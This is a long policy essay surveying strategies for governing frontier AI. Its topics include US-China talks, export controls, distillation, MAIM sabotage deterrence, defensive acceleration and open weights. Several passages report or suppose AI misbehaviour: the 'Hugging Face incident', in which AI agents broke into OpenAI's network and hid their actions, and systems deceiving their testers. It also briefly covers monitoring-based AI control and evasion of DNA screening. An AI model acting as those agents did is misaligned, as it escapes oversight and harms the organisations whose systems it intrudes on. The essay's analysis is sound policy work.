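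On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A planned incident channel would let the two governments warn each other directly. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

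Such a hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a government can pass on only what it knows. In the Hugging Face incident, about 11 days passed before an alert led OpenAI to investigate, so the US government could hardly have warned anyone sooner. To be useful, a hotline also needs monitoring inside companies and rules that make them report quickly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The reported agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President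 Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But it would be very hard to verify, because a drone that waits for a human order may look the same as one that does not. Harack and colleagues also expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to face severe political difficulties.

The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology only days before, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

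### Wider international efforts

China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025. Its stated aims include coordinating AI rules and helping poorer countries get access to the technology. It could give many governments a say in AI policy, but China did not present it as an inspection body. China suggested Shanghai as the headquarters, and the United States would probably be reluctant to give inspection powers to a body based there.

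The international AI summits have brought in more countries without producing binding limits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the next year, leading companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The Paris summit in 2025 gave more attention to economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. World leaders proposed new controls on AI in September 2026, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a limit on frontier AI, did not join them, according to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026).

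### What arms control shows

Nuclear history shows that enemies can cooperate quickly after a bad enough scare. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in October 1962. They agreed on a hotline the following June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. Baker and colleagues think an AI disaster or a near miss could have a similar effect.

The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the United States and the Soviet Union could each detect from outside the other's territory. The negotiators could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those out, and both countries kept testing underground. A hurried AI agreement might likewise cover new chips and very large data centres but leave out small sites. That would slow the leading companies, but it would give less protection as training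 became cheaper.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections too. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Inspectors at chip factories would have a similar job. Chip factories are also easier to find than many weapons sites, because few companies can run one.

Chemical weapons are a closer match in another respect, since ordinary industry uses many of the same materials. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit civilian plants under rules that protect trade secrets. These visits are good evidence that governments can open commercial sites to inspection without ruining the businesses that own them. By July 2023 the organisation's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes.

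Undeclared weapons have been much harder to deal with. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme in the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up a large declared stockpile, but its forces used sarin again in 2017. The treaty lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. An AI agreement could include the same right, and leaders might still be too cautious to use it.

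Missing a cheater may be worse with AI than with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of nuclear warheads, so a few hidden ones would not have decided a war. A hidden AI project could eventually give one country a decisive advantage, or create a system that nobody could control. Plan A offers some protection because AI development continues in the declared data centres, which would probably stay well ahead of a secret one. Under MIRI's Halt, everyone else stops advancing, so even a slow secret project could overtake them if it were not found in time.

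## What would a national lead or mutual deterrence secure?

Some plans for AI safety assume that the United States and China will remain rivals. One goal is a lead big enough for the United States and its allies to decide how superintelligence arrives. Another is deterrence, in which each power can disable the other's most dangerous AI projects, so neither can safely rush. Governments could start on either without a treaty, which appeals to people who doubt that the two countries will agree on inspections in time.

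### Who wants the lead, and what for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be in charge of building superintelligence. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without being formally nationalised.

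His main worry is theft, because he thinks no private company could keep a model's weights from Chinese intelligence for long. He also trusts courts, Congress and the military chain of command to restrain such power better than a company board could, although a project's own leaders might abuse it. He expects competing companies to rush through the automation of AI research, whereas a single project could "spend some of our lead" on safety.

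Aschenbrenner proposes bringing in allies through a pact like the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up building their own. Soon after Aschenbrenner wrote, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI of about human ability. So far the government has left development to competing companies, and the White House Accord did not change that.

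Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to lead in AI because he fears that it could make dictatorship permanent. In June 2026 he compared a country with powerful AI facing a country three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. He has not asked for a single project, but he wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.

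The Trump administration wants the United States to dominate AI. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* (2026) reports that Trump treats AI as a race against China, pushes for fast construction of data centres and power supplies, and supports open models. Aschenbrenner objects to publishing the best models because China could use them freely. Trump has also let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a share of the money, a policy Amodei opposes.

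Aschenbrenner and Amodei see the lead partly as time that could be spent on safety, even if that shrinks the lead. Someone who wants the lead for its own sake has no reason to spend it this way. The two positions conflicted openly in September, when Amodei asked for a slowdown while American companies were ahead, and Trump refused.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Export controls are the main tool for keeping the lead. They cover AI chips and the equipment China would need to make its own. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the government stopped making substantial updates to the controls after December 2024.

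The United States then loosened one of its restrictions. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department began in January to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. Sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's domestic sales, and each shipment carried a 25% tariff. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, but Beijing indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip in China.

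The Commerce Department tightened policy again on 19 November, when it began requiring licences for certain chip shipments to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress is considering three bills that would go further.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely in other countries.
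- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. If talks failed, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies.

The original MATCH bill would have stopped foreign companies from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version lets them service those machines with American permission, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026). This matters because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* notes that China makes no lithography machines that can replace, in volume production, the Dutch and Japanese ones that the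 April bill would have banned.

None of the three bills is law yet. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed to put them in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The White House could still ask for changes. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported in November that the administration had helped draft the bills but had not endorsed them.

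### Stolen weights and copied answers

A lead in chips helps less if rivals can steal the finished model. To prevent theft, Aschenbrenner proposes extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and government protection for data centres. Anthropic's June proposal would instead leave models with the companies, but require strong security, tested by regular attempts to break in.

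A company can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which involves sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This doesn't require stealing anything from the developer's servers. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (Wildeford and Bearman) cites an Anthropic investigation that attributed more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of similar campaigns, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese companies dispute that their progress depends on copying.

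A model's reasoning is especially useful for training other models, so American companies now hide most of it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that customers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes. Chinese developers can run that code and train on whatever works. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so the defences are weakest where a lead may be most valuable. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants the government to act before that automation lets Chinese companies build much faster on what they have copied.

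### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. These comparisons use public models, and American companies often keep their best ones in-house for months. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's average, bringing it to nine.

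A single model release can be a misleading measure of the American lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, which some commentators took as a sign that the lead was vanishing, but it had fallen to ninth by mid-September. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November, suggested that the lead could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rental and distillation.

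The controls' contribution to this gap is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones. On past trends, that alone should give them a 13-month lead, but distillation shortens it by about six and a half months. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese laboratories are also short of capital, so some of the difference in compute would exist without any controls. Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Still, the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases because it can get fewer chips, which suggests that the recent restrictions on rental are having an effect.

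The controls have probably helped keep China months behind, but that is far short of the three-year gap in Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival may not accept being left behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government would see another country's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because that country could use the system to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. The threatened government would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeds. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

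They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies learn what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training, so that the model turns out worse than expected.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it.
4. Armed forces destroy the data centre.
5. The threatened state attacks or threatens other targets, which could lead to a wider war.

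Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. Each side must therefore be able to see the other's work. If China could not tell what an American data centre was doing, it might attack one that was harmless or miss one that was dangerous. Each side must also be able to disable the other's projects. If hackers could not get into a data centre, the other side would have to bomb it or let the project succeed.

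*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore advises states not to protect their projects so heavily that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. It also calls for governments to discuss what would provoke an attack and to accept some inspections. Plan A includes a similar but negotiated arrangement for destroying new chips.

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants to defend American data centres against sabotage. It is hard to protect models from theft while leaving them open to sabotage, because many of the measures that stop a spy from copying a model would also stop a saboteur from damaging it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be easy to notice and could provoke the attacks it was meant to withstand.

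### Objections to MAIM

Critics say MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at fully autonomous AI research by AI systems. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, objects that such systems might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be.

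But everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas AI takes over research gradually and inside private companies. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from August's 26% to 60% and then 90%, a foreign government would struggle to say when the company had crossed the line, even with good spies.

Hidden projects are a related problem. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs enormous, hot data centres that are difficult to bury, and that most companies have lax security. The largest sites are indeed hard to hide, but satellite images cannot show whether a site is automating AI research or answering customers' questions. The lax security may not last, because American companies are now improving it for good reasons.

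A third objection is that sabotage may be too small a punishment. Iskander Rehman of the think tank RAND and colleagues point out that a country which gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, much as it would if the attack took place. Suppose that winning the race is worth *V*, trying costs *C*, and sabotage has a probability *q* of stopping the project. Racing is then worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *C*, and giving up is worth nothing, so the threat deters only if

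*q* > 1 − *C*/*V*.

If winning is worth ten times the cost of trying, sabotage must have more than a 90% chance of success to deter a country from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that escalating attacks and the need to build defences against them would raise the cost. If it rose to half the value of winning, a 50% chance would be enough. They also think MAIM would be useful if deterrence failed, because sabotage could still slow the project.

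The most serious danger is escalation. A government with poor intelligence might attack too early, and the victim might strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this risk comes from the race itself and would be worse without agreed steps and regular communication. They suggest that Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the race would be peaceful without MAIM, but it is less convincing to people who want to avoid the race. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

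Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can replace spying and sabotage with inspections. MAIM would then depend on the same verification technology as a slowdown, though governments might have a stronger reason to pay for it.

### Would the leader slow down?

A lead reduces the risk of losing control of AI only if the leader gives some of it up. Amodei says Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and its six-week training delay is a recent example. Slowing a whole country is harder, because one company that refuses can undermine the effort. Aschenbrenner recognized this problem in 2024, and it is one reason he wanted to merge the companies.

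It is also unclear how large the lead would have to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking this of people in Washington who wanted to get further ahead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She thinks fear of China would keep raising the lead they consider necessary. For example, people point to China's electricity supply, which is about twice America's, although electricity cannot make up for missing chips. They also worry about researchers returning to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

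The United States' present lead over China, about nine months, might not be long enough to solve alignment anyway. Kokotajlo thinks alignment will take a year or more, and using the whole lead would leave the two countries level.

In ChinaTalk's more hopeful account, slowing down may reduce the American lead less than it seems. Chinese companies learn from American models, buy training data more cheaply a few months later and copy methods that Americans have already tested. The article estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait that much longer to learn from it. The delay would allow more time for safety tests, though it would not slow research inside the American companies.

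Cutting compute would slow research directly. If the lead depends on the number of times compute has doubled, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and each accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month estimate. American companies could then give up half their compute and still be nearly ten months ahead, minus whatever China recovers by copying. The relationship might change once AI does most of the research, since extra compute would then also provide extra researchers.

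Trump's refusal in September suggests that the current government would not. A different president might, but a plan that depends on the leader's caution needs a way to ensure it, such as a law that sets the pace in advance.

### Does racing make disaster more likely?

Racing gives each side less time to find faults and more reason to ignore warnings. Aschenbrenner himself describes a scenario in which officials see ambiguous signs that the next system may be misaligned and consider delaying its training by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the current model and is moving ahead. He is not confident that a government project would handle this well, but he thinks competing start-ups would do worse.

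A comfortable lead would ease that pressure, so advocates can argue that tighter controls make loss of control less likely. But the same lead could increase the risk of war. As China falls further behind, it has less hope of catching up and more reason to attack before an American superintelligence is ready. American promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure it. Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race is self-defeating is strongest here, because it depends only on the racers believing that superintelligence would be decisive.

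That belief may be wrong. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could gain a decisive advantage when they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, winning or losing narrowly matters less than the two countries think, and both could reasonably slow down. But the danger of war would remain for as long as their leaders expected the winner to take everything.

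### Bargaining with export controls

Amodei would keep export controls on chips while negotiating with China. A shortage of chips could give Beijing more to gain from a deal or, as Friedman warns, could make any deal look like containment.

The planned hotline and the talks on military AI show that the controls do not prevent all cooperation. But nothing yet shows that the chip shortage has made China more willing to limit its own AI development.

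Controls are also useful in a negotiation only if the United States can offer to relax them. ChinaTalk's analysis of the original MATCH bill found that no later president could have lifted the bill's equipment controls without Congress. That would reassure people who fear Trump will trade the lead away for money, but it would also make it harder for him to trade part of the lead for inspections. The AI Overwatch Act's 18-month block would leave more room for a deal. The Chip Security Act could help with a deal, since inspectors would need to know where the chips are. However, Esposito and Sergi report that Nvidia's tracking technology has already caused friction with Beijing.

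## Could a more resilient society do without limits on AI development?

Halts, capability ceilings and export controls are meant to stop people from building dangerous AI or getting hold of it. Advocates of resilience expect that some people will get past these barriers. They would rather strengthen society's defences, so that powerful AI could spread without enabling a catastrophe. If this worked, governments would not need to restrict development or decide whom to trust with the technology.

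### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen called for faster technological progress. Buterin wanted progress too, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. Some technologies reduce the harm that others can do, and companies seeking profit will not automatically build enough of them. For example, a landlord who installs air filters pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people the tenants would otherwise have infected.

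Buterin calls his approach d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Decentralisation is important because some defences are themselves dangerous. A government that read everyone's messages might catch more terrorists, but it could also use that surveillance against its opponents. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin divided defence into biological, physical, cyber and information defence. He has put $40 million into secure hardware, biodefence and cybersecurity, according to the Argentine news report *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* (iProUP).

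He doesn't think defence is enough. Bitcoinist quotes his warning that "we can't just accelerate the good". He also wants the people who build, supply and use AI to be liable for harm, and he proposed a global "soft pause" mechanism for industrial-scale hardware, according to Coinlive. The pause mechanism would do part of what MIRI's Off Switch is meant to do.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), Buterin rejected Plan C, in which the more careful companies race ahead and then use their lead to work on safety. He thinks it amounts to an open bid for dominance. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists open access to models, distributed defences and international oversight among his alternatives.

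### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor support a similar policy but base it on a different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and expect people to stay in control.

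Their forecast depends on the difference between inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to use the product well. Electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. AI may be following the same path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a July 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the main effects to take decades.

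Narayanan and Kapoor want most safeguards to sit outside the model, where its outputs are used. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no reliable information about whether the sender is a shop or a fraudster. If developers train it to refuse such requests, they block honest customers, and a criminal can still split the work into harmless-looking requests. Email filters and secure browsers work no matter who wrote the message. In biology, the equivalent is to control who can buy dangerous materials.

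They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on open weights. These policies become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also leave everyone dependent on a few models, so one flaw could expose all their users, much as worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

Some of the measures they prefer, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful even if their view of AI is wrong. Others, including open releases, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They acknowledge this risk and advise governments to pursue those measures cautiously.

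### What changed in 2026

Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without the long process of fitting AI into an organisation. Defenders often have to go through it. A hospital may need months to approve a new model that a criminal can try on the day of its release.

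They revised more of their views in September, after the Hugging Face incident. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking. They now think AI agents could plausibly shift the advantage in cybersecurity towards attackers, and they call for urgent action.

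Their main remedy is AI control, which means safeguards outside the model, such as restricted network access and monitoring, that limit what it can do even if it is misaligned. They say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also want companies to be liable for what their AI agents do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see the incident as evidence that problems become visible before they become disastrous, since the agents did little serious harm and hid their actions badly. This is weak evidence, because nobody would have heard about agents that hid theirs well.

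### Fixing software before attackers find the flaws

AI that can break into software can also help the software's owners repair it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack from start to finish. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the model because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations early access through Project Glasswing. *Mythos, Measured* (Mundakkal, 2026) counts 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Mozilla traced 271 fixes in Firefox 150 to one evaluation with the model.

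Mythos may have been a smaller advance for defenders than these results suggest. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) concluded that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

Fixing software flaws takes longer than finding them. Fortune reported that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched at the project's launch, though many software owners had only just heard about them. Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to locate the flaw, then target anyone who hasn't updated. Blank (2026) argued in *Anthropic Mythos* that the model had shifted the odds towards attackers, though how long that advantage will last is an open question.

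Restricting access also leaves most defenders out. LSU's *Shaking Pandora's Box* reports criticism that Anthropic should have made Mythos available to defenders generally. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The Glasswing partners therefore had about a two-month head start.

The defences have held so far, with some strain. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* in October that most of the important recent hacks were done by security testers and caused no major damage, but that everyone was on "borrowed time". Testers had got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software. In November, *AI #195* described a rise in incidents that organisations blamed on AI overloading their systems or on crashes caused by hurried patching.

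AI has made some protection cheaper too. In Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Jean-Denis Greze of the start-up Town said that continuous security monitoring used to be too expensive to be worthwhile, but no longer is. Another founder said many of the flaws came from older systems, so the work might shrink once owners fixed them.

Formal verification could give defenders a more lasting advantage. It uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a particular property for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. It used to require so much labor that verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties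 for 123 open-source software libraries.

Buterin has bet heavily on this approach. In CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he says that almost 90% of his wealth is in cryptocurrency, which would lose much of its value if hackers could break it at will. He also points out the main difficulty, which is that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still leave out something important. A proof also can't stop an employee from giving a password to someone who imitates the boss's voice.

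### Screening DNA orders and preparing for pandemics

Researchers can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Barnett and Scher, who are pessimistic about defence in general, think that monitoring DNA synthesis could reduce some biological risks at a small cost.

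Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, since a terrorist needs just one that does not. A buyer could also divide a dangerous sequence among several companies, or use AI to design one that does not resemble anything on the list. Suppliers could catch divided orders by sharing order information, but catching newly designed sequences requires screening software that predicts what they would do.

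Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adds little to this problem, because information about biological weapons is already online and existing controls on materials would also hinder terrorists who use AI. Those controls would help, but a capable model might be able to diagnose why a particular experiment failed, which a website cannot do.

If someone did release a new pathogen, the next defences would be early detection, clean air and vaccines. Vaccines can be slow to arrive. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, but Britain didn't begin mass vaccination until December, by which time more than a million people had died worldwide. Better ventilation and air filters would work against an airborne pathogen before anyone had identified it. However, owners would have to install them in millions of buildings beforehand, and the benefit is hard to see until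 a pandemic starts.

### Protecting public information

AI can produce false documents and fake supporters in large numbers, so some defences help people judge what they read. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, which makes it harder for one political side to control the system. But collecting those ratings takes time, and a false post may spread widely in the meantime.

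Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using AI to detect coordinated influence campaigns and taxing AI companies to support journalism. Nobody can count the false beliefs that a newspaper prevented, so it is harder to tell whether such measures are working than it is with software, where Mozilla, for example, can count the flaws it has fixed.

### The dispute over open weights

Open weights let a small company or a poorer country run a capable model without depending on an American or Chinese supplier. They also let a hospital keep patient records on its own machines and let independent researchers study how the model works. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, defends open models as part of the answer to AI's risks and considers the chance of an existential catastrophe close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). He has a commercial interest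 in the question, since his company distributes open models and Nvidia has agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion.

The main argument against releasing weights is that nobody can recall them. A company can ban an abusive customer or repair a failed safeguard if it keeps the weights private, but not once others have downloaded them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes a scenario in which a company releases a model with safeguards meant to survive tampering. Researchers later break them without weakening the model, and criminals use the result to attack shops and local governments. Small businesses then have to buy protection from the closed AI companies, so people become more dependent on a few firms even though the release was meant to spread power.

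In July, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can exempt every open model and still deal with catastrophic risks. If an open model were dangerous enough, a government that had promised never to restrict open models could only try to limit the damage.

The Chinese company Moonshot has tried a compromise by leaving advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its open model Kimi 3.1. Buterin supports this, and told his followers that limiting what a model can be used for is much less serious than limiting who may use it. He fears a society in which access to AI depends on a person's credentials and nationality. Narayanan and Kapoor are more wary of removing skills that have both good and bad uses. If a model cannot find bugs, defenders lose a useful tool, while determined attackers can train their own.

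### How much time defenders have

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. The best open models are Chinese, so the average lag of Chinese models, about seven months, is a reasonable guide to how much time they have. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap at a few months at most and conclude that governments should use that time to build resilience.

The difference in hacking ability may be larger. British and American government testers found in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive skills, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2%, according to iProUP. These scores do not show how many months it would take to catch up. iProUP also reports that Moonshot held back K3's offensive skills, so the gap may partly reflect a choice that another developer would not make.

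Whether seven months is enough depends on how fast people install repairs. If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months, about 9% will still be exposed when an open model catches up. If they fix half every six months, about 45% will be. Old industrial equipment and neglected home routers may never be fixed.

The months in which American companies keep their best models in-house help outside defenders only if those defenders get access too. Programmes like Glasswing would be more useful if they began earlier and included the organisations that are slowest to patch.

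### Why biology is the hardest case

Barnett and Scher object that defensive technology would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction that AI makes easier to build. Governments also cannot rely on threats of retaliation, which would not deter a suicidal terrorist. Even strong defences can leave a large overall risk. If the defences in each of Buterin's four areas independently had a 95% chance of holding, there would be a 19% chance that at least one failed.

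They expect attackers to have the greatest advantage in biology. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. Horsepox is not known to harm people, and the team members were expert virologists, but AI could reduce the expertise needed. Protecting whole populations from a new virus also costs many times more than making one.

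Supporters of resilience can answer that a defence need not be perfect. If screening stops most attempts and clean air slows the spread, an attack might cause a local outbreak instead of a pandemic. Barnett and Scher agree that strict controls on the supply of dangerous materials would make defensive acceleration more workable, though they expect this to require much more government involvement. Resilience would then also depend on restrictions, but they would fall on laboratories and their suppliers instead of AI developers.

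Governments have also been reluctant to pay for defences. Narayanan and Kapoor blame a sluggish federal government, and say that officials find it easier to justify restrictions on AI companies than changes to society. They warn that governments that keep neglecting resilience will end up resorting to more burdensome and less effective controls. So far, the evidence suggests that defenders could keep up in cybersecurity if they act quickly. There is much less reason to expect this in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

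### Resilience and loss of control

Defences against criminals would also obstruct a misaligned AI system, which might have to break into computers, order materials or deceive people, just as a human attacker would. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see these defences as the main protection against misalignment. They also expect organisations to test AI in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, which would expose a system that misunderstood its instructions.

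A system that deceived its testers could pass those trials. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings. The Hugging Face incident gives their view some support, since the misbehaviour came to light during testing. But the agents had already broken into OpenAI's own network by the time the company investigated. Better security at banks and hospitals does little to protect against a system that starts inside an AI company, where it can work on its successors.

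Resilience also assumes that defenders have time to learn from each failure, and recursive self-improvement could remove that time. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that his normal-technology framework holds unless there is a sudden break, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He doubts that this is close, because he expects people to remain essential for the parts of research that nobody can write down as a task.

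Nevertheless, Narayanan wrote in September that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without human involvement, is arguably a better target for regulation than compute or superintelligence. Amodei proposed a similar rule two months later. Regulators would need to know how much of a company's research still involves people, which they could hardly learn without evaluators inside the company.

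## How could control of powerful AI be kept out of a few hands?

Air filters, secure software and DNA screening offer little protection against a president or company head who already controls the most capable AI systems. Some advocates therefore rank concentration of power as high as loss of control over AI, as Delaney and colleagues do, or higher.

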